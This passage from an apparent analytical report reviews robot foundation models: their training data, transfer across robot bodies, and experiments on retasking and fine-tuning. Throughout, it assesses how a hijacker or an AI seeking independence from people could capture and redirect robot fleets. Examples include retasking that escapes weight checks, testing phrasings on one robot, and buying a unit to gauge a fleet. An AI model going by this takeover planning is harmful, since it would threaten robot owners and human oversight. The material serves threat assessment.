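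The image generator was trained on web images and videos, so it can generate pictures of arrangements that no robot has recorded. For instance, robots in π0.7's training data moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were critical to success. In a similar test, they told the robot to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier models struggled because their data always showed the opposite, but π0.7 did much better.

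A robot that keeps doing its usual job regardless of instructions frustrates its owner, but it is also hard to hijack. Better instruction-following makes it easier for both the owner and a hijacker to redirect the robot.

Some newer models predict the future without generating images of it. WLA³, which researchers at the Chinese retailer JD published in September 2026, includes a network that predicts numerical summaries of coming camera views. The action expert uses this network's internal signals when choosing movements. The *WLA³* paper (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen other recent models that combine robot control with some form of prediction.

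### Where the training data comes from

The most direct source of training data is teleoperation, because it records what the robot saw together with the commands that moved it. Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of these recordings, covering 68 broad tasks, and on public datasets. They deliberately included clumsy recordings, because a model trained only on flawless ones doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes.

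Robots can also produce data by practising. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6, a model that improves through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results. Ai and colleagues then trained π0.7 on recordings of that practice and of other trials, including failures. To stop the model from copying the failures, they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its software gives the model the labels for quality 5 and no mistakes.

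Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their recordings, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, but more data could make a model trained without labels worse. This suggests that a company with many robots at work could train models on recordings of their ordinary, imperfect work, although somebody still has to score them.

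Video of people is far more plentiful than robot data, but it contains no motor commands, and software that estimates hand positions from it makes many errors. Liu and colleagues therefore train a network to compress the change between two moments into 32 numbers, which they call a latent action. Ideally, these numbers are similar whether a hand or a gripper lifts a cup. The policy can then use human video to learn which changes to make, and robot recordings to learn the motor commands that produce them.

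Simulation can supply training data without physical robots. It provided more than a third of the 9,927 hours of data that Fan and colleagues collected from nine public sources. Simulated steps made up 42% of the stored robot data but only 15% of the data used to train the model.

Ordinary web images and text help too. When Black and colleagues left them out of π0.5's training, the robot was noticeably worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from its robot data.

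### From one body to another

Robots have different numbers of joints, so their recordings can't be combined without some adjustment. π0 uses a list of 18 numbers for every robot, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that goes up and down. A robot with fewer parts has zeros in the unused places. For NEO-VLA, Fan and colleagues instead mark which parts are missing and describe the robot's body, gripper and command rate in the prompt. Their format has room for jointed hands and a head, so it could fit many humanoids.

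Training a model on data from several kinds of robot can improve its performance on each of them. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on wheeled robots doing housework, but only about 400 hours of its training data came from wheeled robots doing that work. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including fixed arms, laboratory robots and the web. When they removed the other robots' recordings from the training data, the model performed significantly worse in mock homes.

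Ai and colleagues tested this more directly with π0.7. They taught it to fold shirts using small, light arms, then had it fold them with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The training data contained no laundry folding by the UR5e pair. The model succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced teleoperators, who also knew the smaller robot but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, succeeded in 80.6%. When partial credit was counted, the teleoperators completed 90.9% of the task and the model 85.6%.

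The model also changed its technique. People steering the small arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above on the UR5e arms, which suited those arms better. It was therefore doing more than replaying recorded movements.

The model's training data already included the UR5e arms doing other tasks, though, so the experiment shows a skill transferring to a familiar body, which is easier than controlling an unfamiliar one. All the robots in these tests had two-fingered grippers, and none had legs. Black and colleagues left open whether π0's approach would extend to walking. So these results are stronger evidence about two-armed robots in general than about humanoids with five-fingered hands.

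Ai and colleagues suggest that companies could teach skills on cheap, light arms and transfer those skills to heavy industrial arms, on which recording demonstrations costs much more.

### Where someone can change the job

The simplest way to give the model a new task is to change its instruction. Whoever takes control of the robot needs a way to send it text and a request that the model's training has prepared it for. π0.7 could spin a desk fan or wipe headphones on request, although Physical Intelligence had collected no recordings of those tasks. It failed when asked to cook a sweet potato, because the job had too many stages.

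A controller can get further by doing the planning itself and giving the model one subtask at a time. This works if the model can already do each step. A person talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used records of such coaching to train a planner that did about as well without the person. Nobody had to steer the arms through the new job. A capable AI could do the coaching instead, or could supply goal pictures if it also controlled the image generator.

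Neither change alters the part of the model that produces movements, so an owner who checked whether that part was still the version the maker had approved would find nothing wrong.

If the model can't do one of the steps, the controller has to fine-tune it. That requires demonstrations of the missing skill, a computer for training and the ability to install new weights (the learned numbers inside the network). To fine-tune π0, Black and colleagues used about 5 hours of recordings for the simplest jobs and 100 or more for the hardest. The controller needs to fine-tune the model only once for each type of robot, since robots with the same body can run the same weights.

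The most drastic option is to replace the whole model. The new model has to accept the robot's camera images and output commands in the format its motors use. That format can be simple. π0.5 controls a wheeled robot by sending 18 or 19 numbers 50 times a second, and any program that sends sensible numbers could replace it. Producing sensible numbers is the hard part, and may require many recordings from the same kind of robot body, unless the controller uses a general AI model and slow movements are acceptable.

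Unlike a welding arm, a robot with a good VLA can be given a new job in two cheap ways before anyone has to change its software. How many jobs these cover depends on what the model has learned, and some prominent roboticists think models will have learned far too little for years to come.

### Goldberg's data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, which is rarer. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) put the largest such dataset then reported at about one year of data, collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

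Goldberg finds problems with each of the obvious shortcuts. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects. A grip depends on friction and on tiny changes in shape that nobody can model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't reliably recover exact finger movements from 2D video. The best data would come from general-purpose robots doing real work, but those robots don't exist yet, partly for lack of data.

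Goldberg proposes starting with narrower robots that already earn money. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels using a mixture of machine learning and conventional engineering, such as calculating an arm's path from its geometry. In four years, the machines collected 22 years' worth of data from more than 100 million parcels. A company can then expand gradually into related jobs. Goldberg accepts that learned models will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he expects this to take longer than the optimists do. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

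The 100,000-year wait assumes that data collection continues at the same rate, which is unlikely with so much money going into it. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the datasets behind language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If robot data grew that fast, it would go from one year's worth to 100,000 years' worth in a little over eight years. If it doubled once a year, it would take about 17. Robot data is harder to get than text because the web doesn't already hold a large supply of it, so the slower pace may be more realistic.

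Robots may also need much less than 100,000 years of data. A VLA starts from a vision-language model that has already learned what cups and kitchens look like, so the robot data has to supply only what that model lacks. When Liu and colleagues increased WLA³'s main body of training data from 5,000 to 20,000 hours, its average success rate on six real-robot tasks rose from 57.6% to 81.9%. π0.5 averaged 66.2% on the same tasks. The latent actions also weaken Goldberg's point about video, because they let a model learn from people without knowing exactly where each finger was.

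Quadrupling the data cut the failure rate from 42.4% to 18.1%, or by about a third for each doubling. If that continued, the failure rate would reach 1% at roughly 2.2 million hours of data, which a company with a few thousand robots could collect in months. This is a crude extrapolation from two points on six tasks, and improvement could easily slow down.

Goldberg's case is stronger on reliability and variety. A robot that fails nearly one time in five is no use on most production lines. By his figures, an Ambi machine handles about 500 parcels an hour and drops a few, a failure rate of around 1%. Ambi's 22 years of data is almost ten times as much as Liu and colleagues used, yet nobody would expect it to teach a robot to fold shirts. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 got much worse at unfamiliar short tasks, while removing a random fifth reduced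 its performance far less. A large fleet that moves the same bins all day would add many hours of data but little variety.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has a different objection. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that the billions being spent on training humanoids won't make them dexterous, because dexterity depends on touch and nobody is collecting the touch data that robots would need. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

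If Brooks is right, collecting the same kind of data faster won't help. A camera can't measure how hard two fingers are pressing, and the hand often hides the object it is holding. π0 receives images, words and joint angles, but no touch data. A gripper that stops closing early has probably caught something, but that indirect hint is very crude compared with what a fingertip feels.

Robots have still done more without touch than this argument might suggest. π0.7 makes espresso, peels vegetables and turns shirts inside out, and it roughly matches models that Physical Intelligence trained specifically for each task. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a demonstration video may show the only success in a hundred attempts. Ai and colleagues counted π0.7's successes over repeated trials, which is better evidence than a video, although Physical Intelligence was testing its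 own product.

Many of these tasks tolerate small errors. A robot can grab a shirt a centimetre from the ideal spot and still fold it. Plugging in a connector requires more precision, as Astra's failures showed. Brooks's objection therefore seems strongest for work with small, close-fitting parts, which includes much of the work of repairing machines. An AI trying to manage without people would need such repairs, including repairs to robots.

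## Experiments with unfamiliar tasks and places

Suppose a robot has learned to put cups in the sink of one kitchen. Doing the same in another house would involve a new place. Putting away a kind of bowl it has never handled would involve a new object, and following an order phrased in an unfamiliar way would involve new wording. Changing a light bulb would be a new kind of task.

A robot can succeed zero-shot in any of these cases, but retasking depends mostly on the ability to do new kinds of task. A robot that can wash dishes in any kitchen may still be hard to redirect to other work. New places also matter to a hijacker, because captured robots are more useful if they can do their usual work in buildings they have never entered.

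### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues used π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model from April 2025, to run wheeled robots in homes that were not in its training data. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms, made beds and hung up towels. The model had, however, trained on housework. Black and colleagues noted that the training data also limited how complicated an instruction the model could follow.

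Figure announced on 17 September 2026 that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, using a model called Helix 2.5. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the robots were working "without any new training". The homes were new to the robots, but Figure had already fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore on recordings made elsewhere, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, explains.

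To keep the homes and objects new to the robot, Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and left the test toys, towels and bedding out of its recordings of the chores. An AI model searched those recordings for overlaps and people reviewed its findings, according to 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's own results. Before each trial, staff scattered 13 to 15 toys, dropped four towels in a heap or messed up the bed.

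The robot passed the toy task if it put every toy in a basket, the towel task if it folded all four towels and put them in a basket, and the bed task if it placed two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. It got no partial credit. It had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

| Chore | Model without human-behaviour data | Helix 2.5 |
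|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 trials (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the weaker model's overall result, but the counts in its chart work out at 8.3%.

The two models had the same design, trained on the same recordings of the chores and took the same tests. They differed only in that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities, while the other model started from random numbers. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The gap was large enough to make the comparison good evidence that recordings of people helped the robots work in new homes.

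Figure's test is weaker evidence about homes in general. The 420 trials took place in only 30 homes, about 14 in each, and trials in the same home share the same bed, floor and lighting. Figure says the robots succeeded at least once in every home, but it chose the homes, all in one region. A reporter for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats (极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026)).

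The chores weren't new to the model even before fine-tuning. Figure says that none of them made up more than 1.9% of the Index data used for training, but a small share of such a large collection can still include many hours of a chore such as towel folding. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, so 1.9% of a single day's intake would be more than 950 hours.

### Why 56% divided roboticists

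Two roboticists quickly criticised the result. Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics is developing its own home robot, pointed out that Figure's robots had failed nearly half the time, and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said the rates proved that robots trained by imitation can't generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works in the new place every time. That definition is too strict to be much use here, because success rates of 8% and 56% would both count as failures to generalise.

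All-or-nothing scoring also understates how well the robots handled individual items. If each towel had an equal and independent chance of success, a robot that finished all four in 62% of trials would get about 89% of individual towels right. On the same assumption, a 40% success rate with 14 toys corresponds to about 94% per toy. Sunday Robotics reports that its model succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes (99.1%), but each attempt involved a single garment. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. Sunday's model still looks more reliable, although the two companies used different items and conditions, and 极客公园 warns against comparing the figures directly.

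The robots were slow at some chores. In one of Figure's videos, a robot cleared up the toys in about a minute and a half, but another took more than five minutes over four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). They recovered from some mistakes. One robot missed the last toy, then tried again from a different angle. Others stepped back to change their stance or walked round to the far side of the bed.

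Helix 2.5 needed less preparation than Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which had learned from data collected in the place where it would work. The new model reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much data about the chores. For someone who has captured a fleet, this matters more than the 56%, because moving the robots to another site would be slow and conspicuous if each building required new recordings.

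Figure expects more data to improve the success rate. It trained four models on growing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure could closely forecast the largest model's error from the smaller models. But a lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into finished chores, because a robot can predict nearly every movement well and still drop a towel.

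### New objects and unusual wording

Figure's *Helix*, which announced the first Helix model in 2025, claims that a robot could handle thousands of unfamiliar objects zero-shot. This is useful, but often only a modest extension of what the robot has learned, since a grip that works on a mug may well work on a jar.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much different changes hurt performance. In their simulated test, a robot had to pick up the object named in an instruction and put it in the right place. After training on the benchmark's own data, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects, 70% with unfamiliar objects, and 50% when the surroundings were unfamiliar too. A new container made no noticeable difference, and π0.5 succeeded in 86% of those trials.

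Unusual wording can lower a robot's success rate more than an unfamiliar object can. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, reworded the instructions for a set of simulated tasks without changing what the robot had to do. When they replaced words with close equivalents, π0.5 still succeeded 95% of the time. When they used roundabout descriptions, such as "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks" for a wine bottle, π0.5's success rate fell to 30% and the older π0's to 7%. Even an irrelevant remark about whether the drawers were open reduced π0.5's rate to 69%.

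Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 is better at this. Ai and colleagues asked real robots to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup" or the fruit on the largest plate. Their earlier models could follow plainly worded requests about the same kinds of objects, but π0.7 did much better on these indirect ones. It did better still when given generated pictures of the goal. In another test, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. Ai and colleagues report a high success rate, but they scored each instruction separately, so a robot could score well without completing a whole sequence.

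A robot that misunderstands unusual wording is a bigger problem for a household than for a hijacker. Someone who asks for a spoon in an odd way wants the robot to understand at once, but a hijacker can rephrase an order until it works. A hijacker could also test phrasings on one robot first and send the best one to all the others.

### Memorised movements and ignored instructions

The simulated tasks that Zhan and colleagues reworded come from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark in which a robot moves bottles, bowls and other household objects. The standard version no longer separates good models from excellent ones; in Zhan and colleagues' tests, π0 succeeded 94% of the time and π0.5 95%. A harder version, LIBERO-PRO, tests whether models reach such scores by understanding the task or by repeating what they learned in training.

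LIBERO-PRO changes a familiar task in two main ways. In one set of tests, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same, so a robot that replays its old movement will reach for the wrong spot. In the other, the objects stay where they were but the instruction names a different object, so a robot that ignores the instruction will fail even if it carries out its old task perfectly.

Xu and colleagues report that π0 and another VLA, OpenVLA, scored zero on both sets. π0.5 succeeded in about 21% of trials when the objects had moved, but in less than 1% when the instruction named a different object. The second figure matters more for retasking, because the robot could see the requested object and had already learned to move similar ones, yet it almost never carried out the new instruction.

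Zhan and colleagues showed the same problem by leaving the instruction blank. π0 still completed 25% of the standard tasks, and π0.5 completed 50%. The scene was often enough to identify the task, so the model could do what it had usually done there. A robot with this problem can appear to follow instructions for months if its owner requests only the usual tasks.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. A recording of one task may contain hundreds of camera images, each with its own correct movement, but only a one-sentence instruction, so a model can learn to predict most of the movements from the images alone. They also argue that training the part that produces movements (the action expert) from scratch on such data sends misleading corrections into the vision-language part and damages its ability to understand language.

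To address this, they train the model in two stages. The action expert first learns from images and movements without any instructions, while the vision-language part stays fixed. Once the action expert can produce sensible movements, they add the instructions and train both parts together. On LIBERO-PRO, their best version succeeded in about 27% of trials with moved objects and 28% with a different requested object. The method also helped models built like Nvidia's GR00T. Some of the failure to follow instructions therefore comes from how people train these models, and better training can reduce it, but the best version still failed in more than 70% of these trials.

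Zhan and colleagues instead adjust the model's choices as it works. The model scores possible movements once with the instruction and once without it, and the program then exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = score without instruction + γ × (score with instruction − score without instruction)

Here γ is greater than 1. Suppose a nearby red cup scores 5 with or without the instruction, while the requested blue cup scores 3 without it and 4.5 with it. The robot would normally reach for the red cup. If γ is 2, the red cup stays at 5 but the blue cup rises to 6, so the robot reaches for the blue one.

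Together with training on reworded instructions, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 76% to 87% across tests in which the researchers reworded, damaged or deleted the instructions. Some of the gain must have come from better guesses about the task based on the scene, rather than from better obedience, because success with a blank instruction also rose, from 50% to 70%.

These benchmarks may make robot foundation models look more rigid than they are. Before testing, researchers fine-tune the models on a limited set of simulated tasks, which encourages memorisation. π0.7's success at reversing familiar chores suggests that broader training helps. But a company may also fine-tune its robots for a narrow job, as Figure did for each of its three chores. Such robots might keep folding towels whatever new instructions a hijacker gave them. Installing the maker's original, broader model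 could solve that problem, if the hijacker had a copy.

Independent comparisons on real robots are harder to run because every laboratory has different tables, cameras and lighting. University researchers launched RoboArena in 2025 to deal with this problem. Evaluators at several institutions run two models on the same task, without knowing which is which, and judge which did better. They choose their own tasks and scenes, so developers can't prepare a model for a fixed list. The resulting ranking compares models more fairly than companies' own tests do. It doesn't show whether the winner is good enough for a particular job, and it shows little about humanoids because the evaluators use a standard robot arm.

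### Tasks that nobody had demonstrated

The strongest claims about new kinds of task are about π0.7. It spun a desk fan, wiped headphones, pressed the plunger of a French press and scooped rice into a rice cooker, although Physical Intelligence had made no robot recordings of those tasks. Ai and colleagues say that success rates often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data, but are between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them.

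The 60% to 80% result is much higher than the results on LIBERO-PRO. One reason is probably that π0.7 is newer and had much more varied training than the fine-tuned models in those tests. Another is that the tasks were short and combined movements the model already knew. Pressing a plunger or scooping rice is similar to pressing or scooping other things.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a task is really new. Their training data covers so many scenes that it may contain related skills that nobody deliberately recorded. Their longer tasks included loading an air fryer, emptying one and toasting a bagel. Their own robot recordings contained none of these tasks, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories.

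Where π0.7's skill with a rice cooker came from matters a great deal for predicting what else the robot can do, though not to a hijacker who needs only that skill. If the model can work out new tasks, its success is encouraging evidence that it could do thousands of other jobs. If it succeeds only when its training data contains something similar, the result is very little evidence that it could repair a server or rewire a pump, because far fewer people record themselves doing those jobs.

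As with folding shirts, π0.7 changed its method for a familiar task, putting a shirt in a bag, to suit a different body. People had shown it how to do the task on a small two-armed robot, holding the bag open with one arm and inserting the shirt with the other. On a larger one-armed robot, it used the longer reach to lift the shirt and drop it in.

The longer kitchen tasks took up to five minutes, and π0.7 completed them only with step-by-step coaching. Earlier models did very badly even when coached, because they couldn't reliably follow the steps. Coaching therefore works only once a model can follow instructions, an ability LIBERO-PRO found missing in earlier models.

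In the Stanford tests, GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, checked the result of each movement before choosing the next. According to 极客公园, this approach has changed what some roboticists expect from generalisation. In an unfamiliar situation, a conventional VLA may repeat the same failed movement, whereas a general model can analyse why the movement failed. This makes Astra's results more relevant to wholly new tasks than a VLA's success in another kitchen.

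### From a single step to a finished job

Many of the jobs that would make a robot worth hijacking have more steps than these tests. Suppose that replacing a part in a server takes 20 steps, from opening the cabinet to closing it again, and that a robot gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The robot would finish about 36% of the time, even though anyone watching a single step would probably think it was competent. To finish 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

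A second attempt at each failed step would greatly improve the result. If a failure does no harm and the second try is as likely to work as the first, the chance of completing a step rises to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and the robot finishes all 20 steps about 95% of the time. If half of the failures are irreversible, such as snapping off a connector, it finishes only about 59% of the time. A robot can almost always pick up a towel or toy again after a failure, but mistakes in machine repair are more often irreversible.

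A hijacker with a large fleet could also retry by sending another robot when one fails. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 91% of the time. The actual chance would be lower because robots of the same model running the same weights will tend to fail at the same towel for the same reason, and all three may get stuck at the same step.

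Laboratory conditions also differ from those a hijacker would face, and are sometimes easier for the robot. Researchers choose tasks that suit the machine, supply the equipment and put everything back after each trial. In one of Figure's videos, a person handed the robot the basket. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor built for data centres, and used four more to generate its goal pictures. A captured robot without a network connection could use only the computer in its body.

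Other test conditions understate how useful the robots would be to a hijacker. Figure counted a trial as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety or if the robot ran out of time. A hijacker who didn't care about broken furniture could let the robot continue, and taking four minutes to fold a towel would still be a success in a job with no deadline.

These success rates therefore can't go directly into the formula for retaskable capacity. They are most useful for jobs like those in the trials, such as moving, sorting and tidying ordinary objects, where a redirected robot would probably be slow and unreliable but able to do some of the work. They give little basis for estimating how well robots would do long repairs. Someone planning to redirect a fleet wouldn't have to rely on published figures. They could buy one robot of the same model, try it on the intended job a few hundred times,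 and know roughly what the rest could do before capturing any.

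## Experiments on teaching a robot a new job

When instructions alone aren't enough, a robot may still learn a job from demonstrations, practice or new code. Physical Intelligence used between 5 and more than 100 hours of recordings to fine-tune π0 for a job. A company that will run the job for years can easily collect that much, but a hijacker may lose the robots within days. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 needed far less, in some cases only one demonstration and an afternoon of practice.

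### One demonstration, then practice

At Carnegie Mellon University, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, tried to teach π0.5 new tasks with as little human help as possible. They began with ten long tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Zero-shot, π0.5 failed every trial. (Its 95% in other LIBERO tests came after researchers had fine-tuned it on the benchmark's own recordings.)

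Kowshik and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to copy one successful demonstration of each task. The robot then usually went to the right objects in the right order, but it fumbled grips and misjudged positions. It succeeded in 33.5% of trials on average, from 4% when putting two groceries in a basket to 84% when moving a single moka pot.

They then froze this policy and added a small network to correct it. Whenever the policy proposes a chunk of movements, the small network outputs an edited chunk, and the robot carries out the edited version. Another network, called the critic, learns from practice to predict how well each choice will turn out. The robot scores −1 for every step until it finishes the task, so a total closer to zero means a faster finish. After each step, training moves the critic's prediction towards this target:

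y = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the score for the step, and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate of the total still to come, given the new situation s′ and the next movement a′. The factor γ, set to 0.999, makes distant scores count slightly less. Suppose the critic's estimate for a grip is −30, but the step scores −1 and leads to a position where the estimate is −20. The target is −1 + 0.999 × (−20), or about −21, so training raises the estimate for the grip.

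To find better movements, the small network generates 16 variations on the policy's proposal. The program keeps the eight that the critic rates highest, adjusts each to raise its rating, and trains the small network to produce the adjusted versions. Nearly all early attempts fail, so the program also stores the successes separately and draws a fifth of its training examples from them.

Practice raised the average success rate from 33.5% to 91.2%, and the rate on the two groceries from 4% to 83%. The robot never succeeded without the demonstration, so it had no successes to learn from in practice. Even five demonstrations without practice produced a success rate of only 78%. DICE-RL, a method another group developed at about the same time, reached 89% on the same tasks after one demonstration, so the result doesn't depend on one team's programming choices.

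On three of RoboCasa's simulated kitchen tasks, average success rose from 22% to 89%. A fourth task, loading a cup and a bowl into a dishwasher and closing it, stayed at zero, and Kowshik and colleagues left it out of the average. Including it would lower the final average to 67%.

A real robot with two arms also learned two tasks. Each took 350 attempts over five to six hours of practice. The robot's success rate rose from 27% to 80% at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate, and from 40% to 67% at sorting two blocks into containers. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so luck could easily explain the improvement with the blocks, but it is unlikely to explain the larger one with the plate.

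A person also had to be there to put the doughnut back after every attempt. Kowshik and colleagues say that failures, resets and safety limit how much a real robot can practise without an operator. A hijacker would therefore need six hours of human labour for each task, unless a second captured robot could do the resetting.

### How narrow the new skill is

The practised robot in simulation coped well with new wording, and rephrasing the instructions lowered its success rate by only one percentage point. It coped much less well when objects moved. Kowshik and colleagues tested this on three tasks and compared the robot with a policy that had copied 50 human demonstrations without practising:

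| Distance moved | One demonstration plus practice | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 64% | 79% |
| 10 cm | 36% | 63% |
| 20 cm | 14% | 25% |

The practised robot's success rate fell from 89% to zero when two objects swapped places. It could put a book in a rack 99% of the time, but only 2% of the time when a different object replaced the book. A bowl with a new shape caused little trouble because the old grip still worked, but the robot almost always failed with a soup container whose new shape needed a different grip.

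More practice can help a robot cope with somewhat larger changes in where objects are placed. Kowshik and colleagues moved the objects by up to 5 cm, then 10 cm, then 20 cm, increasing the distance once the robot succeeded in more than 60% of trials. With the moka pots 10 cm out of place, this raised the success rate from 23% to 75%, about the same as with 50 demonstrations. With the two groceries, the rate rose only from 14% to 29%.

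Practice didn't lead the robot to new ways of handling things, though. The robot improves on the demonstrated movement through small changes, so it rarely reaches a very different grip. Kowshik and colleagues leave open whether each distinct way of doing a task needs its own demonstration. They also point out that their tasks mostly involved picking things up and putting them down, actions that were probably common in π0.5's training data. They haven't tested the method on assembly, tool use or precise work with jointed fingers.

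This narrowness would matter little for a thousand robots moving the same crates between the same shelves, but it would matter a great deal to an AI that needed robots to keep a power station running, because repairs vary and many need a new grip or tool.

### How much earlier training saves

π0.5 could start learning from a single demonstration because it had already learned to handle many other objects. When Kowshik and colleagues trained a policy with no earlier robot training on the same single demonstrations, it succeeded in only 5% of trials.

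The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute measured this saving more thoroughly in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. A large behavior model is the team's name for a robot foundation model. The team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of recordings, which included more than 500 tasks of its own. It then fine-tuned them on individual tasks and compared them with policies each trained on only one task. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots, and the people running them didn't know which policy they were watching.

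On difficult simulated tasks that were not in the earlier training, the fine-tuned models needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the single-task policies. On a real-world task, setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. That comparison uses partial credit because the single-task policy never set the whole table.

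A robot that needs fewer demonstrations to learn a hard job may still often fail at it. The team's hardest tasks also included slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle, and success rates on both were low even with all the data. The fine-tuned model always completed part of each job, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it.

When few demonstrations were available, models trained on more tasks beforehand learned new tasks better. The robots' maker pays for that earlier training, but anyone who later controls the robots and can fine-tune the model also benefits. As makers train models on more kinds of work, new jobs should become easier to teach for both owners and hijackers.

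### Learning in less than an hour

The fastest results so far come from Stanford, where Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLAs through practice on real robots in *EXPO-FT*. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data, the robots succeeded in all 30 trials of every task tested. A robot that fails 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row on a given task, so these results don't establish the reliability that a factory would want. The 19.1 minutes also include only the data the robot recorded, and the people running the experiments presumably spent longer on setup and resets.

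Harder jobs still take far more data. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, examines Physical Intelligence's attempts at a set of challenges called the Robot Olympics. The company collected up to nine hours of data for most of the tasks, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. When unlocking a door with a key, the robot took about five times as long as a person. It also turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. The 19 minutes at Stanford therefore shouldn't serve as a general estimate for a new job.

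Other researchers are trying to make demonstrations easier to provide. *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes adapting a VLA using one video of a person doing the task, with no robot demonstrations or further training. If this works widely, a teacher won't need to know how to steer a robot, and an AI could use existing videos of the job.

### AI models as programmers

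Many jobs also need someone to connect to the robot, read its sensors and write code for it. In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much its AI model Claude could help with this in the first Project Fetch experiment. Ilie and colleagues randomly divided eight researchers into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other team. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone; it got stuck at the beginning, trying to connect to the robot.

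Ten months later, Opus 4.7 could do much of the same work without a human programmer. Ilie and colleagues compared times on four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took less than 10. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

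Opus 4.7 couldn't steer the ball back, but a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that could, so the robot dog's hardware was capable of the task. None of the tasks required the model to work out how the dog should move its legs.

Opus 4.7's speed at connecting to the robot and writing code for it probably matters more to a hijacker than the failed fetch task. Someone who captured several makes of robot would have to learn each one's software, and the model did that for an unfamiliar robot in minutes.

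### AI models as planners

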